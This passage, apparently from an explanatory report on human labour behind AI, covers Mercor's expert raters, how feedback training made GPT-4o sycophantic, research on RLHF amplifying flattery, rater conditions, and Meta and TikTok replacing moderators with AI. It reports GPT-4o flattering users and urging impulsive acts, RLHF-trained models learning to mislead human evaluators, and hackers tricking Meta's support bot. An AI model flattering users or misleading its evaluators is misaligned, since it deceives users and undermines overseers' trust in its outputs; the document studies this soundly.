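Katie Williams, a video editor who had captioned and rated clips for Mercor for six months, told The Wall Street Journal, "I joked with my friends I'm training AI to take my job someday," according to Futurism. A screenwriter interviewed by Dzieza called the work "the gig economy to the very extreme", according to Longreads.

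Some of these experts had already lost work to AI. Katya blames ChatGPT for the end of her career in content marketing. Chris wrote episodes for a television company until it cut his role, and he later learned that the company was drafting episodes with ChatGPT. Their experience is good evidence that AI can displace writers, but they lost this work before either of them wrote a rubric, so their rubrics didn't cause it. They also don't represent their professions, because writers with plenty of work have less reason to apply to Mercor.

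Many jobs involve dealing with people, which may protect them from AI. Mary L. Gray, who wrote *Ghost Work*, a book on the hidden labour behind automated services, says in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) that technology researchers have no training in how people deal with one another. Malone concludes that the experts may not be training AI to take their jobs. A lawyer can more easily list what a good contract contains than explain how to calm a frightened client. But a law firm might still employ fewer lawyers if AI drafted the contracts.

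Foody argues that better models increase the demand for experts, because every company has its own systems and standards that a model has to learn. He has an obvious interest in this being true, but there does seem to be plenty left to teach. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 AI tests cover 208 of 923 American occupations, including 5 of 7 in law but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. The map leaves out the labs' private tests and any public tests that AI has already mastered. It also doesn't show whether AI can do the jobs that nobody has tested.

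Demand for AI training work is growing, and PYMNTS reports that data annotator is fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing US jobs. But these jobs do little for a screenwriter who wants to write screenplays. To find out whether training AI on expert data destroys jobs, researchers would have to track employment and pay in the professions whose expertise the labs spend most on, and compare them with similar professions that the labs have mostly ignored.

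Mercor's forecasts suggest that experts will receive a smaller share of its revenue. The company expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 per cent in 2030. If the forecast is right, at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue could go to contractors, compared with about 67 cents now. They could still earn more in total if revenue grows fast enough.

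In July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, which builds copies of office software for AI agents to practise on. Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback for certain tasks. Someone would still have to define what counts as doing a task well, but an agent could then practise it thousands of times without more work from an expert.

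## How human feedback made GPT-4o flatter its users

AI companies pay experts to write rubrics partly because people's approval is an unreliable guide to whether an answer is good. OpenAI unintentionally demonstrated this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had started to flatter people. Willison (2025) cites a case where it called an absurd business idea genius. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with users or praising them when the facts don't justify it.

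OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, describes worse effects than bad business advice. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare effect could reach many people.

### The reward for a thumbs-up

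OpenAI trains each update much as it trained InstructGPT, first on sample answers and then to raise a score. The score now combines several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects what the model learns.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

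This can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but the flattering answer scores 2 points higher on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If those ratings count for 20 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.4 points, but if they count for 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

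The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were probably not the only cause. OpenAI had also changed the model's memory and given it fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Some of the flattery also predated the update. In March, OpenAI's leaders were already getting emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The Decoder reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored after withdrawing the update, had its own problems with sycophancy.

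### Why the testers' doubts didn't stop the release

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety tests, and experienced staff try out the model. The company then runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The automated tests and A/B tests of GPT-4o looked good, but none of the tests in the release process tracked sycophancy. According to the New York Times article, as carried by Khaleej Times, users preferred a version that staff called HH, and they were more likely to come back to it daily.

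By OpenAI's account, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times investigation, however, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. On either account, OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than a few people's impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

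OpenAI trusted its A/B test results more than it should have. It had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, and the tests counted the same kind of rating, along with other signs that users were pleased, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass. The testers' impressions were a more independent check because they didn't come from the feedback used to train the model.

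OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. It then promised to test new versions for sycophancy, to block a release for bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first and to put more emphasis on users' long-term satisfaction.

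GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, flattered users less. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's figures, which show that GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early tests on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying ones. OpenAI could evidently reduce flattery once it measured it. It is harder to know whether its managers would now listen to testers who noticed a fault that no test measures.

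### How training magnifies a small bias

Training on human feedback pushes a model towards the answers people approve of, including wrong answers that they regularly approve. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. If a user states a false belief, the model can agree with it or correct it. Light training makes agreement more common if answers that agree earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user.

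Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with a user's false belief 55 per cent of the time. Under the formulas given earlier for InstructGPT, with a penalty of 0.1 for drifting from the original model, full training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4. A model that agreed in 20 per cent of its answers before training would then agree in 65 per cent. If it knew the subject well and had agreed in only 1 per cent, it would rise to 7 per cent. The same rater bias therefore increases agreement more where the model was already unsure.

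Raters can partly prevent this by rating the worst answers very low. For example, they might prefer agreement by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten, but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth, where the flattery is blatant. The average reward would then be higher for correcting the user than for agreeing, so light training would reduce flattery. Heavier training would increase it again, because the model would learn to avoid blatant flattery and give the less obvious kind that raters prefer.

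Shapira and colleagues also tested the theory on quiz questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question they collected 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer sycophantic more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Choosing by score can therefore increase or reduce flattery, depending on what the reward model has learned.

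They suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. They haven't tested this, but if they're right, ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be a particularly risky source of training data, because users rate replies to their own messages.

One proposed remedy is to subtract points whenever a detector finds the model agreeing with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues proved that a penalty of the right size is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they haven't tried their version in training. The method depends on the detector recognising subtle agreement, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

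### How often people prefer flattery

Anthropic's researchers had measured the problem about 18 months before the GPT-4o update, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that brown sugar is healthier than white. They wrote short corrections like "I don't think that's right", and had a model write longer corrections with explanations, as well as persuasive answers that supported the mistake. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the persuasive answer higher than the short correction 95 per cent of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

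The team then showed crowdworkers the persuasive answers and the explained corrections, and collected 1,330 choices, five for each misconception. The workers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

The 95 per cent figure overstates the problem, because a short correction is unhelpful even when it is right. The false answers were also unusually good, since the team had told the model to deceive people and kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The results on explained corrections are more worrying, because both the false answer and the correction gave reasons.

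Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 project. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply a worker chose, although truthful replies also had an advantage. No single quality changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports later experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality.

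Agreement isn't always flattery, however, because sometimes the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 paper from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues), therefore used an AI grader to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched people's verdicts on about 92 per cent of test items.

| Source of the comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (percentage points) |
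|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment, with annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore doubt that human feedback teaches flattery simply because people like to see agreement. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. The people, questions and instructions all differed between the datasets, so nobody can say which mattered most. The average preferences were modest, but training can magnify a small bias.

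Replacing human raters with AI doesn't necessarily reduce flattery. A small model the team trained with AI judges agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often when the judges emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. The team had picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen ones sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. Putting a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, even without any training. It raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models, which fits OpenAI's suspicion that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse.

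Training can also make raters' mistakes more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. People had three minutes for each reading question, and their error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent in one version of the experiment and from 40.8 to 48.2 per cent in another. They had ten minutes for each computer program, and their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent.

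### Can working conditions change a model?

If raters' mistakes affect a model, the working conditions that cause those mistakes might too. For that to happen, tiredness, short time limits, low pay or distress would have to change raters' judgements in a consistent way, the changed judgements would have to alter the reward model, and the reward model would have to alter how the chatbot behaves.

There is some evidence that judgements change during a long project. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had three students label the mood of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement between the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in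 a row, as people do when they stop paying attention.

Fatigue may not be the whole explanation. The later batches coincided with coursework deadlines and the end of term, and the students labelled them at increasingly different times. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. They also sped up, from about 20 seconds a tweet to under 9, but speed had no clear connection with agreement.

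Time limits could still matter for harder work, such as the fact-checking that Google's raters do in five minutes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that hurried annotators may rely on superficial features of an answer, and recommends pay that doesn't penalise careful thought. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators made many errors under time limits, but everyone doing the same task had the same limit, so the experiment can't show how many errors more time would have prevented.

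Low pay per task gives workers a reason to pass the job to a chatbot. For their paper *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 each in June 2023 to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and checked its results against records of what the workers had typed and pasted. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model.

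That estimate is based on just 46 summaries, and the team had chosen a task that is tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how often raters do the same. There are also accounts of the practice among the Brazilians who classified posts for Meta and the GlobalLogic staff who rated Gemini, but they don't give a rate. When a rater asks a chatbot which answer is better, the chatbot's choice is recorded as a human preference.

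*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, July 2026, revised September 2026) suggests that raters under sustained strain may also come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. A model trained on their choices would then comfort distressed users for longer before suggesting practical help.

This is a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence on people who rank answers. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and the labelling of harmful text, such as the work at Sama. The same workers may also rank chatbots' answers, and may read accounts of suicide and abuse while doing so, but public sources don't show how often either happens.

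The later steps are easier to establish. In one of the paper's examples, 20 per cent of ratings come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the comforting answer. This shifts an even split among all ratings to 53 to 47 in favour of the comforting answer. With a drift penalty of 0.1, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would, once fully trained, give the comforting one 77 per cent of the time. The 20 per cent and the 15 points are illustrative, but the arithmetic shows that even a small effect of working conditions could matter.

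The evidence is therefore weakest at the first step. Working conditions can plausibly make labels less consistent, but nobody has shown that they push raters' rankings in a particular direction. Tired raters might favour flattering answers, short ones or whichever comes first. The GPT-4o case doesn't settle this, because the new feedback came from its users, and OpenAI has not blamed the working conditions of paid raters.

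An AI company could test fairly cheaply whether rushing raters changes a chatbot. It could give the same pairs of answers to two similar groups of raters, one with three minutes per pair and the other with as long as they wanted, then train a reward model and a chatbot on each group's choices. A difference between the chatbots would show that the time limit had an effect. Testing the effect of raters' distress is harder, because the researchers would have to avoid harming the raters.

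### Which safeguards remove a shared error

When developers collect many ratings, individual raters' mistakes cancel out if they are independent of one another. If each rater has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better answer, the majority in a group of five will pick it 68 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent of the time.

Hiring more raters makes the majority less accurate when most raters are likely to make the same mistake. If a wrong answer is fluent enough to fool 60 per cent of raters, a majority of five will pick the better answer only 32 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2 per cent. The same applies if a short time limit or a confusing instruction pushes everyone in the same wrong direction.

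Recruiting a varied group of raters may help more than recruiting many similar ones. The small gap in Community Alignment is consistent with this, though its annotators also had different instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters and a better balance between examples where the user is right and ones where the user needs correcting. If the user is right in nearly all the examples, the model can learn that agreeing is itself rewarded.

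Quality checks are good at finding careless individuals, but what else they catch depends on their design. The students' agreement over the whole Setswana project was 0.76, which counts as excellent on the usual scale, but this overall figure hides a decline in the last three batches. Comparing batches would have revealed the decline, while looking for suspiciously fast work probably would not have. Checks that reward agreement with colleagues can do harm, because they penalise a rater who is the only one to notice an error.

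Developers face a similar problem when they test a reward model on ratings they held back from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if those ratings come from the same people, working under the same conditions, as the training ratings, the test can't reveal a bias the raters all share. A better check uses questions that someone reliable has answered separately, with enough time to get the answers right.

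Expert raters help most when the error comes from a lack of knowledge. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to ChatGPT, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. But even experts may turn to chatbots when their deadlines become too short, as Mercor's retail specialist did. Their knowledge also doesn't help if managers ignore it, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

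AI assistance can help raters who lack time, for example by finding the sentence in a long document that contradicts an answer. It can also improve the reward model directly. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored, the reward model selected less sycophantic answers. But an assistant helps only where its mistakes differ from both the raters' mistakes and those of the model under review, so asking Gemini to check Gemini gains little.

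## Meta and TikTok replace moderators with AI

Content moderators are losing work to AI that learned from their decisions. By June 2026 Meta was using language models for about half of the review requests that used to go to people. It planned to raise that share above 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year, according to *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report.

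The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) makes clear that the 90 per cent is a share of the moderation workload, and only for specific formats. The headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) wrongly presents it as a share of staff.

### How platforms moderate a post

Suppose someone posts a photo of pills with the caption "my new best friends". Software scans the post. It may compare the photo with known illegal images and run classifiers like the one OpenAI trained on labels from workers in Kenya. The post's score for drug sales might be too low for automatic removal but too high to ignore.

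In the past, a moderator would have decided whether a post stayed up. A platform can now give the post to a language model along with the written policy, which might ban offers to sell drugs but let people talk about their own treatment. The model should leave up a post about someone's own treatment, but remove it if the caption gives a price per pill. Older classifiers struggle with such distinctions, as they do with satire and new slang.

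The platform then refers some posts to people because the model is unsure or a mistake would be serious, for instance if the next step is a report to the police. It also has to choose a suitable moderator for each post. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta told the Guardian it has a system for sending Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. A user whose post is removed can appeal, and a person or another model then reviews it.

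This outline simplifies Meta's system, which The Guardian described as a combination of language models and older algorithms that is opaque even to the company's employees.

If a moderator decides that the post about the pills can stay up, the platform can add it to the examples that train its next model. Meta trained its language models on reviewers' past decisions in this way. The platform can also test the model by checking whether it reached the same decision as the moderator. The moderator shouldn't see the model's answer first, because a tired person with a long queue may simply agree with it. If moderators keep disagreeing about such posts, the policy team can add a sentence on jokes about prescriptions to the policy. A model that takes the policy as input can apply the new sentence without retraining.

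Automation reduces the number of these decisions. A platform that sends one request in ten to people gets a tenth as many new labels, most of them about unusual posts. It also needs people to check random samples of what the AI decided alone. To measure an error rate of about 5 per cent to within one percentage point, they must check roughly 1,800 posts. Repeating this for each of ten policies in each of 80 languages would take more than 1.4 million decisions. Meta's supplier required the Brazilians who checked posts about floods to review 40 an hour. At that pace, the checks would take around 230 people a month.

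### What Meta's test results measure

In 2025 Meta claimed only that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that these vendors include the consultancy Accenture.

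In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and had a mistake rate more than 60 per cent lower. They also found 5,000 attempted scams a day that no review team had caught. In a broader test, one system reduced views of ads containing scams and other serious violations by 7 per cent. That result is less impressive but may be more informative, because it measures what users saw.

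Meta promised to deploy each system only once it consistently did better than current methods. It said experts would design, train and evaluate the AI and make the most complex decisions. People would keep "a key role" in reports to law enforcement and in appeals from users whose accounts it had disabled. This wording doesn't guarantee that a person will read every such appeal.

Meta later reported much smaller gains. On average, its AI makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and finds 10 per cent more violations, according to the company's statement in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). The doubled detection and 60 per cent drop in mistakes that Meta reported in March applied only to adult sexual solicitation, one of several examples it chose for the announcement.

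AI can make fewer mistakes than reviewers overall and still do worse in some areas. Suppose reviewers make 300 mistakes on sexual solicitation and 700 on hate speech. AI could make 120 on solicitation, 60 per cent fewer, and 750 on hate speech, 7 per cent more. Its total would be 870, which is 13 per cent lower than the reviewers' 1,000.

Meta did not disclose, for either set of figures, how many posts it tested, in which languages, or who decided the right answers. It also did not say how often human reviewers make mistakes. A 13 per cent improvement would reduce an error rate of 10 per cent to 8.7 per cent, but would barely change an error rate of 1 per cent.

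It is also unclear whether people and AI judged the same posts. Suppose people get 4 per cent of easy posts and 25 per cent of hard ones wrong, while AI gets 4 per cent and 30 per cent wrong. If the platform gives AI the easy posts and people the hard ones, it will record an error rate of 4 per cent for AI and 25 per cent for people, even though people are as accurate as AI on easy posts and more accurate on hard ones.

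Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation, but The Decoder reports that it recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. In its statement, Meta doesn't say which model the 13 per cent figure refers to, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. To check the AI's decisions in the added languages, Meta needs people who speak them, and it may never have employed any as reviewers.

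The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires companies to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, including its possible error rate. These reports could provide some of the missing context, but the companies calculate the figures themselves, and the results depend heavily on the method. Suppose AI removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, and users successfully appeal 100 of those wrongful removals. A company that counts only successful appeals would report an error rate of 1 per cent instead of 10. Its figure would also exclude any harmful posts that the AI left up.

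No one seems to have independently tested Meta's new systems. Researchers could do so if Meta gave them a random sample of posts, including ones it had left up. Fluent speakers of each language would judge the posts without seeing what the AI or Meta's reviewers had decided.

### Wrongful removals and missing colleagues

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published the concerns of several unnamed Meta employees. They said the AI has trouble with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removes posts that break no rules. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff. This employee had several times tried to raise a problem with a moderation team and found that the whole team had gone.

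These accounts and Meta's averages could both be accurate. Employees who deal with disputed cases see the AI's failures more often than its successes, and an average across all posts may not reflect how well the AI handles a minority language. But the accounts suggest where independent testing should start.

One employee also said that AI can make mistakes on a greater scale because it works faster. AI that makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes per post but reviews ten times as many posts will make 8.7 times as many mistakes as people would. It would also find many more real violations, so users might still be better off. Mistakes that come from one repeated misunderstanding are harder to excuse, because a model that misreads a political slogan can remove posts from everyone who uses the slogan, while a moderator who misreads it removes only the posts in one queue.

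Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 incidents of account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, more than six times the earlier rate. These counts are weak evidence about AI, because the group may have become better known and nobody has published how many of the incidents involved automated decisions. The group also said Instagram restricted or suspended accounts supporting Brazil's president during the election runoff, but Meta said most of the Brazilian takedowns followed court orders or electoral rules.

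Employees told the Guardian that they couldn't rule out that political considerations had influenced how Meta designed its systems, and one said AI offered "plausible deniability". Meta called claims of politically motivated enforcement "baseless". Outsiders have little means of settling this, because if a manager lowered the score at which a classifier removes posts in one country, the result could look like a series of errors. An auditor would need a record of who changed which setting and when.

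Users may also find mistakes harder to correct. One employee said even people who know someone at Meta struggle to reach anybody who can help. Under the March plan, an AI assistant explains why Meta removed a post and helps the user follow an appeal. Hutchinson reports that hackers broke into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support bot. The bot handled customer support rather than moderation, but the case shows the risk of letting AI resolve account problems.

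Meta also leaves up posts that it should remove. Harrison Dupré cites Futurism's finding that AI-generated videos of child abuse stayed on Meta's platforms after users had reported them. A moderation system can wrongly remove some posts and wrongly leave up others, so Meta would need to publish data on both kinds of error for each type of content.

Katie Paul's Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), covers the whole company. In January 2026 Meta's leaders drew up a plan to hand much of their employees' daily work to AI agents, and they explored shrinking many teams by up to 60 per cent. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May, a tenth of its staff, but cancelled planning for a second round in November.

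By then Meta's own data suggested that its agents weren't producing the results it expected. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, reports that changes to the company's code had risen by 220 per cent in a year, but new or updated features had risen by only 36 per cent. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks had risen by 40 per cent. These figures concern software, so they don't measure the accuracy of moderation. But Meta had planned deep cuts before it had shown that its agents could do the work, which is a reason to want evidence for its promise to test moderation AI first.

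APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that the May cuts included staff from the teams that deal with abuse and disinformation. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, fears the effects will be worst in countries where online abuse has already led to violence. It points to the rise in hate speech on X after Elon Musk cut the platform's safety staff. But X also relaxed its rules and restored banned accounts, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the staff cuts.

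### The job cuts

*TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Dan Israel, 2026) lists TikTok's largest European cuts. *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (Eurofound, 2026) cover two of Meta's contractors.

| Employer | Place | Date | Jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Netherlands | Before August 2025 | 300 | Israel |
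| TikTok | Germany (Berlin) | Before August 2025 | 150 | Israel |
| TikTok | London | August 2025 | 300 | Israel |
| TikTok | Dublin | Announced July 2026 | 667 | Israel |
| Telus, for Meta | Barcelona | 2025 | 2,062 | The Straits Times |
| Covalen, for Meta | Dublin | Late 2025 | About 300 | Eurofound |
| Covalen, for Meta | Dublin | Announced April 2026 | About 700 | Eurofound |

Some reports give a much lower figure for TikTok in Dublin. Meath Chronicle's *TikTok eyes 300 redundancies in Dublin* (2026) mentions 300 redundancies out of about 2,000 staff. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) explains that about 300 is the net loss, after counting 320 new posts that TikTok also planned. The new posts would help dismissed moderators only if they could get one.

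AI may not have caused all these job losses. Telus cut its jobs before Meta's March announcement, because its contract with Meta had ended. The platforms have also moved some work to cheaper countries. The link to AI is clearest at Covalen, where Eurofound attributes the 2026 cuts to Meta's strategy of relying less on outside suppliers.

In Barcelona the main unions agreed to the redundancy package, but a smaller one, FIST, sued both Telus and Meta. On 15 September 2026 FIST asked a court to cancel the dismissals, which it called retaliation. More than half of the affected workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin. Telus can argue that it had lost the contract. Because FIST also sued Meta, the court may have to consider the client's responsibility, as the Kenyan courts do. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026)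 reports that former TikTok moderators in London are also fighting their dismissal.

### The dispute at Covalen

Covalen's staff in Dublin went on strike in January 2026, after the first round of cuts. They wanted the firm to recognise their union, review pay and improve sick leave and redundancy terms, according to the Communications Workers' Union's *Covalen workers to strike in Dublin over union recognition* (2026). Recognition was a central demand because Irish law lets employees join a union but doesn't generally oblige a private employer to negotiate with it.

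Covalen offered affected staff the legal minimum of two weeks' pay per year of service plus one extra week, with weekly pay capped at €600, according to the Communications Workers' Union's *Workers at outsourcing firm Covalen to take strike action* (2026). Someone with four years' service who earned €600 a week would get €5,400. TikTok's offer in Dublin included a month's pay for each year of service, which would give the same person at least €10,400.

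People with less than two years' service have no right to statutory redundancy pay. The union accused Covalen of trying to dismiss some workers just before they reached two years. Employment dates would show whether an unusual number of dismissals came shortly before then.

In April, Covalen told staff about the second round in a short video meeting where they couldn't ask questions, according to WIRED's *‘It’s Undignified’: Hundreds of Workers Training Meta’s AI Could Be Laid Off*. Workers went on strike again in May and protested outside Meta's Dublin headquarters. An official from the union said outsourced workers couldn't go on being "the shock absorbers for the AI transition", according to RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin*. Covalen replied that it was consulting staff, following the required procedures and offering support through its employee assistance programme.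 Meta said it was approaching the change "thoughtfully" and would report on how the AI performed.

The union also complained that the Irish government had not answered its requests for help with the larger cuts at Covalen. A minister had publicly promised support to Meta's employees when Meta announced its own redundancies. The Irish Examiner's *Laid off workers at Meta contractor Covalen to mount strike action* adds that the union wants to end "cooling-off" periods, which keep former staff from taking other jobs in the sector. These periods are particularly hard on people whose experience is mostly in moderation.

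### The work that remains

Elton reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them automatically. The other removals could still number more than five million, and that doesn't include videos that people reviewed and decided to keep. The 97 per cent figure doesn't measure how many removals were correct.

The people who label material for the AI that replaces moderators don't have secure jobs either. About 500 of the 700 Covalen workers whose jobs were at risk in April were annotators, who checked what Meta's AI models produced against the company's rules on dangerous and illegal content. One told WIRED, "It's essentially training the AI to take over our jobs". The cuts are consistent with that, but Meta may also have moved the labelling elsewhere.

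Some of this work has gone to Meta's own employees. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reports that the company moved 7,000 people into AI roles in May and told Reuters that its reorganisation included shifting staff to tasks such as producing training data. Meta also caused particular anger by introducing software that recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements so that AI agents could learn from them. Better-paid staff thus faced the prospect of training their replacements, as some of Google's raters believed they were already doing.

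### Who sees the worst material

The best argument for replacing moderators is that nobody should have to spend all day looking at abuse. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that she saw terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. The diagnoses of former moderators in Nairobi make the danger hard to dismiss, though they don't prove how much of the illness the work caused. Meta intends to give AI the "repetitive reviews of graphic content", which would spare people the harm of watching it.

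Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the journalist Charles Arthur's point that people object when moderation traumatises workers, and also when AI takes over and jobs and accountability are lost. Heer thinks Meta will be criticised either way, but blames this on its decision to build platforms too large to manage. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't settle how a platform of this size should treat the moderators it still needs.

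The work could become worse for the moderators who stay. Suppose 100 moderators review 200 posts a day each, and 5 per cent of the posts are graphic, so each moderator sees ten graphic posts a day. AI then starts reviewing 90 per cent of all the posts, including 70 per cent of the graphic ones, and the company keeps ten moderators, who still review 200 posts a day each. The moderators now see 300 graphic posts a day in total, down from 1,000, but each moderator sees 30 instead of ten.

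Nobody has published the figures needed to check whether this is happening at Meta or TikTok. It is plausible at Meta, which plans to keep people involved in the highest-risk decisions, such as reports to law enforcement, which can involve some of the worst material. But the companies aren't cutting only routine jobs. One of the employees who spoke to the Guardian said Meta was also removing full-time staff who handled complex cases. In an open letter that Israel quotes, the union said the TikTok staff in Dublin whose jobs were threatened included specialists in child abuse, violent extremism and self-harm, as well as people who write the rules. TikTok didn't answer Israel's questions.

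A company can reduce each moderator's load by keeping more moderators. If 30 moderators shared the 300 graphic posts, each would see ten a day, as before, but the company would save less on wages.

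## Remote staff who assist Waymo's cars and checked Amazon's shop sales

Driverless cars also send difficult cases to people, but a car may be stopped in traffic until someone responds. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses remote assistants to answer questions from its cars. Amazon has used people to check and label video from shops without tills, where cameras and sensors detect what each customer takes.

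### From a question to an answer

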